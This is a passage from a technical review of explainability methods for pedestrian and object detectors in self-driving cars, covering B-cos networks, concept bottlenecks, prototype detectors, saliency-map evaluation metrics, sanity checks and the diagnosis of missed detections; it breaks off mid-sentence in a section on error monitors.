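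Even exact explanations can be hard to interpret. Some B-cos networks learned to give every class a high score based on the edges of the image, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps correctly highlighted the edges, so users learned little about the object from them. Böhle and colleagues solved this by changing the training targets so that the networks relied on positive evidence.

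### What would a B-cos detector need?

Both papers tested B-cos networks on image classification, and in 2022 Böhle and colleagues described their effect in other tasks as an open question. Much of a detector could use the same method. The convolutions in the backbone and head can become B-cos layers, and the steps that enlarge and add feature maps in a pyramid are already linear. Every class score would have its own row of total weights, so two pedestrians would get separate maps without an extra step.

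The sides of the box would be harder to explain. B-cos weights become readable because training pushes class scores up or down as far as possible. A box coordinate instead has a specific target value, which is close to zero for an anchor that already fits the object well. The contributions would still add up to the right number, but training would put less pressure on the weights to resemble anything a person could recognise. Engineers would have to test whether maps for the left edge are still useful.

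The sum would not cover non-maximum suppression, so even an exact explanation of every candidate's score would not show which box suppressed which. DETR does not need suppression, but its output slots start from learned numbers that do not come from the image, so part of the score could not be attributed to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues accept a similar gap in their transformers, which add learned position information to the image features.

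Lidar poses a different problem, because an input of zero always contributes zero. Black pixels in a photograph would therefore never receive credit, so Böhle and colleagues give each pixel six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. A lidar detector would need something similar for empty space, since PointPillars sometimes infers an object from the shadow it leaves in the scan. Each column could have one value for "occupied" and another for "empty". But then every column would contain data, even though most are normally empty, and the detector would lose much of its speed.

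The coordinates of lidar points would also need rescaling. A B-cos unit's output can be no larger than the length of its input vector, so a point 50 metres away could produce a much larger output than one 10 metres away just because its coordinates are larger. The 2022 version of the method also increased running time by up to 60%. A 60% increase would slow PointPillars to 39 scans per second, still fast enough for a scanner that turns ten times per second.

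### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck first estimates concepts that people have named, then calculates its prediction from those estimates. A simple pedestrian detector might calculate its score as 2 × "head" + 1 × "legs". If a parked van hides a woman's head, "head" might be 0.1 and "legs" 0.8, for a score of 1.0. An engineer could change "head" to 0.9 and see the score rise to 2.6, which would show more clearly than most other explanations that the hidden head caused the low score.

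Lee and colleagues describe "concept leakage", in which concept values can also carry information beyond what their names suggest, and this information helps accuracy. For example, small differences in the value for "head" might encode whether there is a crosswalk, which the next layer could then use. The engineer would see a plausible head score and not notice that it also carried information about the crosswalk.

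*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes as concepts, written partly by a language model and partly by people. The network scores how well each description fits the camera image, and a transformer uses these scores over several frames to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead. The scores could help explain why a car increased its distance, for instance because another car cut in. But the descriptions refer to the whole image, so they cannot explain a particular bounding box. The transformer also receives the car's earlier speeds, steering angles and distances, so its predictions depend only partly on the concepts.

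The accuracy results are mixed, though Echterhoff and colleagues call them competitive. On highway recordings, the average distance error was 0.97 with concepts and 3.79 with ordinary ResNet features in the same setup, while an earlier opaque system had an error of 0.28. For the steering angle, the error was 0.70 with concepts and 0.03 with ResNet features.

### Does interpretability make pedestrian detection safer?

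Feifel, Bonarens and Köster wanted to build a detector whose safety engineers could argue for as they do with ordinary software. They started from DO-178C, an aviation standard under which developers break general requirements into detailed ones and trace each to a piece of code. The parts of an ordinary neural network don't have clear enough purposes for requirements to be traced to them.

Their detector compares each cell of a feature map with prototypes of a pedestrian's centre. Close matches raise the confidence score, and a further layer estimates the person's height. The width is always 0.41 times the height, so a pedestrian 100 pixels tall gets a box 41 pixels wide, even if she is pushing a bicycle. The researchers wrote six detailed requirements, including one that confidence scores must come from an interpretable process, and linked each requirement to a part of the network.

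Feifel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and their evidence that the detector meets the requirements is qualitative. Their work usefully shows how a manufacturer could organise a safety argument around prototypes, but it does not establish that an interpretable detector misses fewer pedestrians. They also acknowledge that the backbone remains opaque, and a prototype match is only as meaningful as the features it is based on.

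Later work replaced the general prototypes with body parts. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025), a dissertation, the detector learns from labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. This avoids much of the work of labelling heads and legs by hand, because a simulator can automatically label which pixels belong to which body part. According to Feifel, organising the network's features around body parts also improved its performance on real images. An earlier paper, *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster), reports the same advantage.

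Better performance on unfamiliar images would make the car safer even if nobody looked at an explanation, because the improvement would come from the way the network learns. This benefit therefore supports this kind of training more directly than it supports Rudin's argument that people need to understand the model.

### When birds look like cars

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to prototype networks. Baniecki and Biecek took a network that recognises bird species and replaced its bird prototypes with parts of cars. After further training, the best version still named the right species in 85.7% of cases, compared with 87.2% for the original. One of its explanations matched a bird's eye with a headlight, at a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

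A user would notice that a car part is the wrong reason to identify a bird, but a picture of another bird would look convincing, even though the network may be responding only to its colour. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that people see a sensible match because they expect one, and that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean. In a second experiment, they altered networks for medical images so that adding a small mark to an image changed the diagnosis. The explanations often left out the mark and highlighted plausible parts of the image instead.

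Both experiments required full access to the network, so they do not show that honest developers would produce such misleading prototypes. Replacing prototypes also works only on networks that tie them to training patches, as Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge. Other researchers are trying to repair the design by aligning prototypes with real object parts and separating colour from other features. For critical uses, Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottlenecks, because labels fix what each concept is supposed to mean. However, they knew of no research on whether hidden marks could fool those networks too, and labels do not prevent leakage.

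The criticism applies less to PIEDet, which shows no training patches and so cannot mislead users with a false example, though it also gives them less information. ProtoP-OD is more vulnerable because people have to name its prototypes by looking at where they are active. A safety assessor should therefore not accept a prototype called "head" just because it is active on heads. The detector's developers could remove that prototype's activation and show how the detections change, an experiment that Rath-Manakidis and colleagues suggest for future work.

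### The cost in accuracy

For images, the evidence on Rudin's claim that interpretability need not cost accuracy depends on the design and on the size of the network:

| Design and test | Ordinary version | Interpretable version |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoP-OD, COCO (average precision) | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| ProtoP-OD with one active prototype per cell | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| PIEDet, ExDark (mAP@0.5) | 64.4 | 69.1 |
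| B-cos ResNet-50, ImageNet (% correct) | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet (% correct) | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| B-cos vision transformer, smallest size, ImageNet (% correct) | 70.3 | 60.0 |
| B-cos vision transformer, largest size, ImageNet (% correct) | 75.8 | 75.1 |

The B-cos results for transformers are a concern for driving because the car's computer limits the size of the network, and the smallest version lost more than ten points while the largest lost less than one. Böhle and colleagues expect the B-cos version of ConvNeXt to lose less with better training, since other researchers had carefully tuned the standard training procedure for the ordinary version.

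ProtoP-OD shows most directly how much accuracy is lost by making a detector readable, because its versions differ mainly in how much information passes through the neck. Average precision is 38.0 when all 300 prototypes are active to some degree in every cell, 36.7 when about eight are active, and 33.3 when only one is. The last version is the easiest to read, since a single coloured map shows everything that the transformer receives from the backbone.

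PIEDet avoids this loss of accuracy, but it restricts the network much less. All the features in a cell still contribute to the class score, and the box branch works as before. Its higher accuracy probably comes from the additional training losses. Used alone, the loss that keeps prototypes apart raised the ExDark score by 2.1 points, but the one that concentrates responses on objects lowered it by 5.8 points and helped only when combined with the size limits for each grid. PIEDet therefore supports Rudin's claim about accuracy only for a modest kind of interpretability, in which people can see where a class score is high but not what produced it.

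## How can we tell whether an explanation is correct?

A heat map is harder to check than a detection, because an engineer can compare a detection with the street scene, but nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used. People usually judge the map by whether it makes sense to them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be badly misleading, because some of the methods it tested produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. The paper compared these methods with edge detection, a simple filter that marks outlines in an image. Such a filter would trace the woman at the kerb, and many viewers would accept the result as an explanation of the detector's box around her, even though the filter doesn't use the detector.

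Researchers have replaced visual judgement with several scores and experiments. None of these measures correctness directly, and they often rank different explanation methods as best.

### Heat on the object

The pointing game checks only whether a heat map's hottest point lies on the object. A map with a single dot at the centre of every predicted box would therefore score close to 100% on correct detections without using any information about how the network made them.

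The opposite error, giving a faithful map a bad score, matters more for safety. If a detector finds the woman because of a crosswalk beneath her, the hottest point of a faithful map lies on the crosswalk, which the pointing game counts as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are based on the assumption that the model uses only the object, not its surroundings.

Another common score, the share of heat inside the box, depends strongly on the object's size. A uniform map puts 0.67% of its heat in the woman's box of 40 by 100 pixels, but 33% in the box of a car that fills a third of the image. *On the black-box explainability of object detection models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods on images from two robot workplaces. The hottest point of each D-RISE map lay on the robot's gripper, but the gripper's box contained only about 1% of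 the heat.

Another method slides a small blank square across the image and records how the detection changes. In one dataset, up to 98% of the heat in its maps fell inside the boxes, far more than for any other method. But the square was too small to disturb the detection of a person, so the method produced no maps for people, and the average excluded these failures.

### A deletion curve for two pedestrians

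A deletion score measures how quickly a model's output falls as pixels are removed from the image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the output fell sooner. A detector produces several outputs for each object, so its score depends on which one the engineer measures.

Suppose the woman at the kerb scores 0.9 and a man across the street scores 0.8. Map A explains her box correctly and highlights only her. Map B makes Grad-CAM's mistake and highlights both people. The engineer removes a quarter of the pixels at a time and records either the highest "pedestrian" score anywhere in the image or the score of a box that still overlaps hers:

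| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, class only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Map B, class only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Map A, class and box | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Map B, class and box | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Each area is the step width, 0.25, times the sum of the scores, with the first and last scores halved. For map A and the class alone, this is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.61. The class-only version rates map A, the correct one, three times worse than the wrong map, because the man keeps the "pedestrian" score high after the woman has disappeared. Map A gets the better result when the score also tracks the box.

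Andres and colleagues define the second version formally and call it D-Deletion. At each step they record

$$y_k = \max_j\; O_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[C_j = C_t]\cdot \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) > \gamma]$$

where $O_j$ is the confidence of box $j$, and the other two factors are 1 only if the box has the target's class and overlaps the target by more than a threshold $\gamma$. The effect on real images was as large as in the example. In photographs of a table with many identical batteries, D-RISE's maps for single batteries had a deletion score of 0.62 by class alone and 0.03 with the box included.

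The ranking of methods also changed. LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the detector's responses to masked images, had the best average by class alone (0.20, against 0.24 for D-RISE). With the box included, D-RISE led by 0.03 to 0.08. However, the battery dataset has only seven images, and the numbers are unstable. D-RISE has a class-only score of 0.36 on these images in a second comparison in the same paper, which also used 5,000 masks.

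The result also depends on the overlap threshold. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for explaining detectors, requires an IoU above 0.9 in one version of its tests. If the woman's box moves sideways by 3 pixels, its IoU with the original is 37 / 43, or 0.86. The test then records a score of zero, although the detector still finds her. With a threshold of 0.5, the same shift would make no difference.

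### Images that no camera would record

A deletion curve can fall for two reasons, and it looks the same in both cases. The removed pixels may have contained the evidence for the object, or the detector may be reacting to an image full of blank patches, which it never saw in training.

Detectors can react strangely when an object is covered. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hogan (2025) covered parts of a vehicle in a drone photograph, and the detector labelled it a truck or an "awning-tricycle", depending on which parts were covered. When Hogan covered the whole vehicle, the closest match was a different object.

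The gripper images of Andres and colleagues suggest a similar problem. Each image contains at most one gripper, so class-only deletion and D-Deletion should give nearly the same score, but for RISE the scores were 0.26 and 0.006. The detector must often have still predicted a box labelled "gripper" that didn't match the original one. Either the original box had changed shape, or the detector had found a gripper somewhere else in the damaged image.

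Engineers can partly correct for this by also removing the same number of pixels at random, or in the order given by another object's map, and reporting the difference. Hogan's test of Grad-CAM lacks such a comparison. Hogan added noise to drone images, with the most noise where the map was hottest. About 38% of the boxes no longer had a match, and the detector's confidence in the others fell by 78% on average. But equally strong noise in random places might have done much of the same damage.

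Two insertion scores are comparable only if both tests started from the same kind of image, because a blurred street still contains a person-shaped smudge that a grey rectangle lacks. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues ran sanity checks on faithfulness scores and concluded that they are unreliable.

### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers, or when they train the network on randomly shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues introduced both tests for classifiers. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that failed. It follows the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values at every ReLU, which produces unusually clean pictures.

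Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used three detectors trained on COCO: the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the one-stage SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They explained the detectors' outputs with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a smoothed version of each that averages maps over noisy copies of the image. They randomised more and more of the weights, starting from the last layers, and compared the saliency maps for 15 images.

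A numerical measure of image similarity showed that all the maps changed when the weights were randomized, and the researchers wrote that every method passed. They also scored the maps by eye, deducting points if a randomized network's map still looked like an edge drawing, still highlighted only the object, or showed artefacts such as a checkerboard. EfficientDet scored 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation, whose maps kept a checkerboard pattern after the weights were randomized. The paper's conclusion accordingly describes only EfficientDet as passing.

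Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. Their scores only partly support this. With integrated gradients, the best and worst detectors differ by 2 points, but on Faster R-CNN, switching from guided backpropagation to integrated gradients changes the score by 4. EfficientDet has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to discard and becomes an ordinary gradient method. Its good result on that detector is therefore little evidence of how well guided backpropagation itself works.

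For the label test, the researchers trained one SSD detector on correctly labelled images of marine debris and another on random classes and distorted boxes. All four explanation methods gave different maps for the two networks, but for some kinds of object only the intensity and texture of the maps changed. An engineer should repeat the test for each class, because a method that responds to the training data for cars may not do so for cyclists. The researchers did not run this test on EfficientDet, although they credit it with passing both tests.

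In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the failures Adebayo and colleagues found may come from the chosen tasks rather than the explanation methods. If a picture contains one object and little else, even a good method may have little else to highlight, so the maps look alike for a trained network and one with scrambled weights. Guided backpropagation passed their version of the test, which used images with several or partial objects. Street scenes usually contain many objects, so the weight test should be more informative for driving than for photographs of single animals.

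An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM's map [0, 1, 0, 1] would change if the weights changed, but it is wrong about the first pedestrian. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE's maps became unintelligible after they randomised the weights, and *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) illustrates the same test for a newer method with an example from DETR. Such results show that a method is not just an edge filter, but not that its maps highlight the right evidence.

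### When the tests disagree

DExT contains one of the most detailed sets of automatic scores for detectors. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests while tracking seven quantities: the class probability, the box's IoU with the original, the distance it moved, its width, its height, and the two coordinates of its top left corner. They ran both tests on the single output that produced the box and again on the detector's final list, for a total of 28 scores. Smoothed guided backpropagation did best overall, plain integrated gradients came last on all three detectors, and no method explained both the class and the box well on all of them.

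The toolkit and the sanity checks come from the same four researchers and cover the same detectors and methods, so their results are easy to compare. For Faster R-CNN they almost contradict each other:

| Method on Faster R-CNN | Rank by deletion and insertion | Visual score after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed guided backpropagation | 2 | 1 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 3 | 5 |
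| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 |

The two methods that ranked highest by deletion and insertion scored worst in the weight test. This may be because removing edges and fine texture harms almost any detector, so a map that resembles an edge drawing can do well on deletion without reflecting what the detector being explained has learned. SSD had the most faithful explanations by the automatic scores, but EfficientDet did best in the sanity checks.

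Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, tried to bring order to this with a common framework of seven measures in three groups: location, faithfulness and complexity. They compared D-RISE, G-CAME and D-CLOSE, which resembles D-RISE but hides regions that follow the image's own contours at several scales. These are the results for the YOLOX detector on COCO:

| Measure | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
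|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.644 |
| Pointing game | 87.9% | 86.6% | 94.3% |
| Share of heat inside the box | 35% | 18% | 67% |
| Sparsity (hottest value / average) | 25.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Seconds per map | 70 | 99 | 0.4 |

D-CLOSE also led on faithfulness, and G-CAME on location and speed, for Faster R-CNN and for the PASCAL VOC dataset. G-CAME's lead on location fits its design, which concentrates the heatmap near the object's centre, so an engineer shouldn't choose a method by the pointing game.

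The sparsity figures are harder to believe. A value of 2.8 means that G-CAME's average heat is about 35% of its maximum. If 67% of all heat lies inside the box, the box must fill at least 0.67 × 0.35, or 24%, of the image. Most objects in COCO are much smaller. Averaging over many images could make this calculation inexact, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

ODExAI names no overall winner and describes its comparison as a toy experiment. It suggests that future work compare each method with a deliberately bad explanation, which would make scores on different scales easier to compare. Such a baseline may be more useful to a safety assessor than additional measures.

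### Tests on driving data

In *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared explanations on KITTI as well as PASCAL VOC. KITTI's images contain more objects than PASCAL VOC's, and the objects are smaller. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN with backbones of 50 and 101 layers, and added a YOLO detector for KITTI and a version of Faster R-CNN that learned only to place boxes.

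To explain a box with Grad-CAM, they turned its coordinates into a single number, either the length of its diagonal or the diagonal's slope. The woman's box has a diagonal of about 108 pixels and a slope of 2.5. Neither number changes if the whole box moves 20 pixels to the left, so these maps can explain a box's size and shape but not its position. The averaging step that made Grad-CAM highlight both pedestrians also affects these maps.

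Nogueira and colleagues found that D-RISE and guided backpropagation gave the most localised maps, and that D-RISE highlighted more meaningful regions. They relied mainly on visual judgement, supported by some numerical scores. Because guided backpropagation did poorly in the weight tests, a sharp map of a car is weak evidence that the method's explanation is correct.

Hogan recorded a dataset from a small electric car in summer and winter, with exact object outlines, and devised the "Wrapping Game" to test explanations on it. The test draws a tight outline around all pixels whose heatmap value is above a threshold and calculates its IoU with the object's true outline. It repeats this for many thresholds and reports the best average IoU. Grad-CAM reached 0.36 on the summer images. Hogan's own method, DetDSHAP, which passes approximate Shapley values back through the network, reached about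 0.59.

This test is even stricter than the pointing game, because only a map that covers the entire object can get full marks. If a detector recognises pedestrians by their head and shoulders, which make up a quarter of the outline, a perfectly faithful map scores about 0.25. In an earlier trial, DetDSHAP scored 0.75 when the detector was more than 95% confident but only 0.27 when its confidence was between 30% and 35%. Hogan suggests that the method may struggle in uncertain cases. But the detector may have used only a small part of those objects, in which case the maps were correct.

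Hogan also tested DetDSHAP by removing the filters it gave the least credit and checking whether the detector still worked. The method gives every filter in the network a share of the credit, so this test doesn't depend on where the heatmap is hottest. Hogan removed 2.5% of the filters at a time from a vehicle detector trained on road images, retraining it briefly after each step. Hogan could remove about 95% of the network's parameters before performance dropped much. When Hogan chose the filters by layer-wise relevance propagation, an older way of passing credit back through a network, performance collapsed at once and never recovered to more than half its original level.

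Both versions had the same retraining, so the comparison is fair. However, it only tests how well filters are ranked, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a correct map of the image. Two tests disagree here too, because the older method looked better than DetDSHAP in the Wrapping Game when Hogan counted all detections.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can get closer to knowing the correct explanation by adding a shortcut to the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO's training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. The detector should learn to rely on the dot, and a correct explanation should show that it does.

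The experiment worked, at least in the examples shown. A dot placed on empty background made the detector report a fire hydrant, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. Moving the dot from the corner into the box made the predicted box narrower, so the dot had influenced position as well as class. The average map for all hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner, which would have alerted a developer who didn't know about the dots.

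Even here the correct explanation is only partly known. On test images without dots, average precision for the two classes fell by only 11% and 13%, so the detector could still recognise most hydrants by their appearance. For an ordinary hydrant with a dot, nobody knows how much the detection depends on the dot and how much on the hydrant's appearance. In another example, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle. The paper's main text attributes this to the hydrant's top, which resembles a bottle top, while the caption attributes it to the dot.

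Hogan repeated the idea with markers on cars in drone images, using KernelSHAP, which hides groups of similar pixels and estimates a Shapley value for each group. Hogan also trained a control network without markers. For one marked car, the map for the biased network showed strong positive evidence at the marker, while the map for the control network showed slight negative evidence there. The control is useful because a method that only highlights conspicuous spots would have highlighted the marker for both networks.

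Across a larger sample, the hottest point lay on the marker in 92% of cases. For the control network, it lay inside the labelled box in 75% of cases and inside the detector's own box in 98%. These numbers look better than they are, partly because the markers were at the centre of each car, where a dot in the middle of the box would also have landed on them. Placing the markers at a corner, as in the D-RISE experiment, is a harder test.

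KernelSHAP also searched only the box and a margin around it, so it could never have found a shortcut farther away. If the margin adds 50% to the width and height, the box fills 44% of the search area, and a random point would land inside it 44% of the time. The method also did worse on small objects. By a stricter measure, which required the hottest region to overlap the marker with an IoU of at least 0.5, it succeeded for 70% of medium and large cars but only 52% of those under 27 pixels across.

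Neither experiment used street scenes. A version for driving could add a patch of road paint beneath most pedestrians in the training images, train a control network on images without the patch, and then move or remove the patch in the test images. An explanation method that misses the patch should not be trusted to find a real crosswalk shortcut. Such a failure is a real possibility, since prototype explanations of Baniecki and Biecek's altered networks often left out a planted mark. Finding the patch would be encouraging but would not prove that the method can find real shortcuts, which may be spread over half the image and much less conspicuous.

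### Do the maps help people?

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to its reader. For DExT, Padmanabhan and colleagues asked 52 people, including researchers, engineers and office secretaries, to compare pairs of maps for the same detection. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. People preferred smoothed guided backpropagation for the two one-stage detectors. For Faster R-CNN, they preferred smoothed integrated gradients, which had ranked only third by deletion and insertion.

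Each participant made seven comparisons, for a total of 364. With three detectors and six possible pairs of methods, that is about 20 comparisons per pair for each detector, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The participants also could not know which map was correct, and the study measured only which one they preferred.

In a second task, which is more relevant to driving, the participants saw four ways of combining the explanations of all detections in one picture. The most popular, which draws a coloured polygon around the important pixels for each object, got 89 of 156 votes. People mostly rejected all four when there were more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. Hogan's road images contain 9.7 labelled objects on average, so a typical street scene is at that limit.

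In the D-RISE study, 32 people compared maps from YOLOv3 with maps from a smaller and much less accurate version, using only objects that both had detected correctly. They rated the better detector's map higher in 50% of answers and the worse detector's map higher in 27%. The maps therefore gave some information about which detector was better, but choosing a detector from a single map would often have led to the wrong choice. Zhao and Chan's test, in which people identified the person a map referred to, did have a right answer, but it measured whether the map was specific, not whether it was faithful.

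None of these studies used street scenes or asked people to predict a detector's errors, which an assessor needs to do. An experiment could test this by having engineers study a detector's results on one set of street scenes, with heat maps for half of the engineers. They would then look at new scenes and predict which pedestrians the detector will miss. If the maps raised the share of correct predictions from 60% to 70%, the researchers would need about 350 independent predictions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This is roughly twice the number of comparisons in the DExT study, and a carmaker could easily collect that many. The experiment should also include a third group with maps from an edge filter, since convincing but uninformative maps could make engineers more confident without making them more accurate.

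## Can explanations catch missed objects and errors on the road?

A missed pedestrian is often a detector's most dangerous error, but the final output contains no box for that pedestrian, so there is no detection to explain. Some methods can still investigate the miss afterwards if someone marks where the pedestrian was. Warning the car about a miss while it is driving is much harder, because nobody is there to mark the location and there is very little time.

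### Explaining a box that the detector never drew

D-RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, compares the detector's candidate detections in each masked image with a target detection, which the engineer can specify by hand. For a missed pedestrian, the engineer enters the corners of the pedestrian's labelled box, sets the objectness to 1, and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The map then shows which parts of the image bring the detector's candidates closest to that target.

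Suppose the best candidate in one masked image has an IoU of 0.7 with her box, an objectness of 0.3, and probabilities of 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "pole". Its class similarity is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.32, so the mask gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.07. Most other masks will have low weights too. But, as with PIEDet's maps, rescaling the colours can make weak evidence look strong.

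YOLOv3 missed a backpack in one photograph, yet the saliency map for the labelled box highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector had useful features and probably lost the object in a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features. The map supports only a first guess, because the straps could also be highlighted when a candidate box scored slightly too low. Running the detector once and checking its candidate boxes before suppression would show which happened. A well-placed box with a score of 0.8 suggests that suppression removed the object, while a best score of 0.04 suggests that the network failed to detect it.

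A gradient method needs a score that the network computed. RetinaNet scores even the anchors it discards, so a score exists for a pedestrian it missed. In Faster R-CNN, the first stage may have dropped the pedestrian's proposal, in which case the second stage never computed a class score for her. An engineer could add the labelled box as an extra proposal and take the gradient of the new score, which would show how the second stage would have classified her. To explain why the first stage dropped her, the engineer needs the gradient of that stage's objectness score.

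False detections are easier to explain than missed objects because the detector outputs a box for them. But a reader still can't tell from the explanation map that the box is false. FFAM's average maps for correct and false lidar detections, for example, looked similar.

### Can hiding the surroundings bring back a missed object?

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed numbers on failures. They applied Visual Precision Search to Grounding DINO's errors, with the labelled box and class as the target. They then checked whether the detector found the object when only the map's top-ranked regions were visible. A success required an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above the detector's usual threshold:

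| Failures corrected | ODAM | D-RISE | Visual Precision Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, wrong class | 33% | 50% | 70% |
| COCO, missed | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| LVIS rare classes, wrong class | 9% | 29% | 53% |
| LVIS rare classes, missed | 5% | 19% | 30% |

Hiding other regions of the image made the detector find 41% of the missed COCO objects, so those images contained enough evidence to detect them. Chen and colleagues attribute one miss to a corkboard in the scene and another to the difficulty of telling similar objects apart. A developer could respond by collecting images with more varied backgrounds. This test does not explain the other 59% of misses.

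The success rate may also be inflated. The search tries thousands of combinations of patches and keeps those that make the detector report the target, so some may produce the right answer by accident. Running the same search on boxes that contain no object would test this. If the detector reported a pedestrian in 20% of the empty boxes, the 41% would mean much less.

All these results rely on a box that a person drew, so someone must already know the object was there. That works for a labelled test set or a crash investigation. A moving car would need another source for the box, such as a second sensor or the tracker's last position for a pedestrian the detector has just lost.

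### Which objects do cameras and lidar miss?

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues studied misses without opening any network. They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. A match required an IoU above 0.3 in the view from above. These are the results for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, in per cent:

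| Objects | Neither | Camera only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 |
| Cars | 23.0 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 |
| Pedestrians | 37.1 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 |
| Within 10 m | 5.2 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 |
| 10–30 m | 19.7 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| 30–50 m | 35.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 |
| Beyond 50 m | 58.3 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The camera was the only detector to find 16.8% of traffic cones but just 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few lidar points. Cao and colleagues also stress that camera-only detections peak between 10 and 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar, although lidar-only detections were twice as common there.

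To find out why objects were missed, they trained a classifier to predict the four outcomes from an object's properties, including its distance, direction, class, size and number of lidar points. They then used Shapley values to work out how much each property contributed to each prediction. They compared each object only with others in the same distance band, because comparing a pedestrian at 45 metres with trucks close to the sensor that return hundreds of points would be misleading.

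The most influential property changed with the object's distance. Within 10 metres it was the number of lidar points, from 10 to 30 metres the object's class, from 30 to 50 metres the size of its box, and beyond 50 metres its distance. The last band has no upper limit, so distance can vary more within it and have a larger effect. An object that was both far away and had few lidar points was harder to detect than the sum of the two separate effects would suggest.

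Some of these findings also held on KITTI and Waymo. Pedestrians were again more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera detector, at 11.2% against 3.8% on KITTI and 14.8% against 5.1% on Waymo. The leading properties in the nearest and farthest distance bands were also the same. On these datasets, a classifier trained on nuScenes reached about 90% of the accuracy score of classifiers retrained on them. The findings about the 10–30 metre range and about combined properties come from nuScenes alone.

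These Shapley values explain the extra classifier's predictions, not the computation inside either detector. The study's rule that neither detector finds distant pedestrians with few lidar points held in 82% of cases. But one of these pedestrians may have gone undetected because she stood against a bus shelter, and only a method that examines the detector's response to her scene could show that. The dataset analysis is better suited to deciding which data to collect or where to add a sensor. It omits weather and lighting, which the datasets don't record for each object, and doesn't count false detections.

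### How much time does a moving car have?

At 40 km/h, a car's control signal must be ready in less than 90 milliseconds, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). The car covers one metre in that time, and detection, prediction and planning all have to fit into it. The explanation methods from earlier sections take this long:

| Explanation | Time | Distance at 40 km/h |
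|---|---|---|
| ODAM, one map | 0.002 s | 2 cm |
| ODAM, 100 maps for 20 detections | 0.2 s | 2.2 m |
| OccAM, 300 runs for a whole scan | 6 s | 67 m |
| PhaseWin, 50 patches, one box | 7.5 s | 83 m |
| D-RISE, 5,000 masks for a whole image | 70 s | 780 m |

The times come from different detectors and graphics cards, but better hardware would not eliminate differences this large. Masking and region search are too slow to use during driving. Gradient maps could be fast enough for a few objects, and so could attention maps.

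Nobody in the car would have time to look at the maps, however, so a monitor has to condense each map into a number and compare it with a threshold. The practical question is whether that number predicts errors better than signals that take less computation.

### Numbers that warn of an error

The simplest signal of a possible error is the detector's own confidence, but detectors can be very confident about objects unlike anything in their training data. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) try to recognise such objects from the features inside the backbone. For every detected box, SAFE cuts the matching region out of the feature maps of a few sensitive layers and condenses it into a list of numbers, which a small additional network turns into a score between 0 and 1.

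That small network never sees an unfamiliar object in training. It learns to distinguish ordinary training images from slightly altered copies:

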